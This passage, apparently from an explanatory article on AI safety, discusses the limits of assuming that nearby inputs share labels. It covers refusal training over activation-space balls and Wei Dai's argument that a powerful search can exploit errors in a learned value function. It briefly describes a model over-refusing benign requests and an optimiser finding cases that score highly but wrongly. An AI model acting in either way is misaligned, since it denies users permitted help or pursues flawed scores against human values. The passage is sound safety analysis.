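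This claim is difficult to check because nobody can list the texts inside a given ball. Suppose a request to kill a frozen computer program and a request to kill a person have activations less than ε apart at an early layer. Training the model to refuse throughout the ball around the second request then teaches it to refuse the first. Step 4 can reveal such conflicts only for the ordinary requests it includes. A harmful request in unusual wording can also lie outside the ball, where the training objective doesn't apply.

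The ball also changes during training. Updates that alter f₁ change which texts fall within the same radius. If the activations double in size, a fixed ε covers half as much relative change. An L2 radius in pixel space at least means the same thing for every model.

### Judging how good a situation is

In 2024 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected to using the assumption when the label is a score for how good a situation or an action is. Suppose an AI system learns a function that gives these scores, then searches for options that score highly. The function may be right on almost every ordinary case and still be unsafe, because a powerful search can find strange cases where the function is wrong.

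Adversarial training may not be a remedy, because it needs a set of allowed changes and correct labels for the altered cases. Wei Dai points out that for a very capable search, the set might have to include every possible change. Wei Dai also does not think that trainers can get correct labels by the standard shortcut of copying the label of a nearby case that people have judged.

Two descriptions of a medical operation can be identical except that the patient agreed to it in one and refused in the other. Almost any distance that compares descriptions part by part puts these two close together, but people would judge the operations very differently. A smaller radius could separate them, but a search over all possible situations would quickly leave such small regions. Letting the score change gradually with distance does not help either, because consent changes the correct score abruptly.

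Wei Dai considers the alternative of asking people directly about whatever cases the training process produces. This removes the assumption about nearby labels, but it is slow and expensive because current learning methods need so many examples. At three seconds each, the 484,000 judgements behind LPIPS would take about 400 hours. If judging a complicated situation took ten minutes, the same number would take about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person. Adversarial training also keeps producing new cases as the model changes, and each would need its own judgement.

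Human judgements may also fail on cases chosen by a strong search. Wei Dai cites the "perceptual wormholes" of Gaziv and colleagues, who altered photographs so that most viewers named a category the researchers had picked in advance. If moral judgements can fail in a similar way, asking people for labels could add wrong ones to the training data where accuracy matters most.

One reply to Wei Dai was that larger models may come to classify images more as people do. When an object's shape and texture point to different labels, people go by shape about 96% of the time, and one very large vision model did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier model. Wei Dai answered that other differences might remain, and asked why models that make fewer errors on familiar cases should also agree with people on unfamiliar ones. Wei Dai proposes working out how people reach sound answers to philosophical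 questions, then using that understanding to correct errors in human judgement and extend human values to new situations, but nobody yet has a method for doing this.
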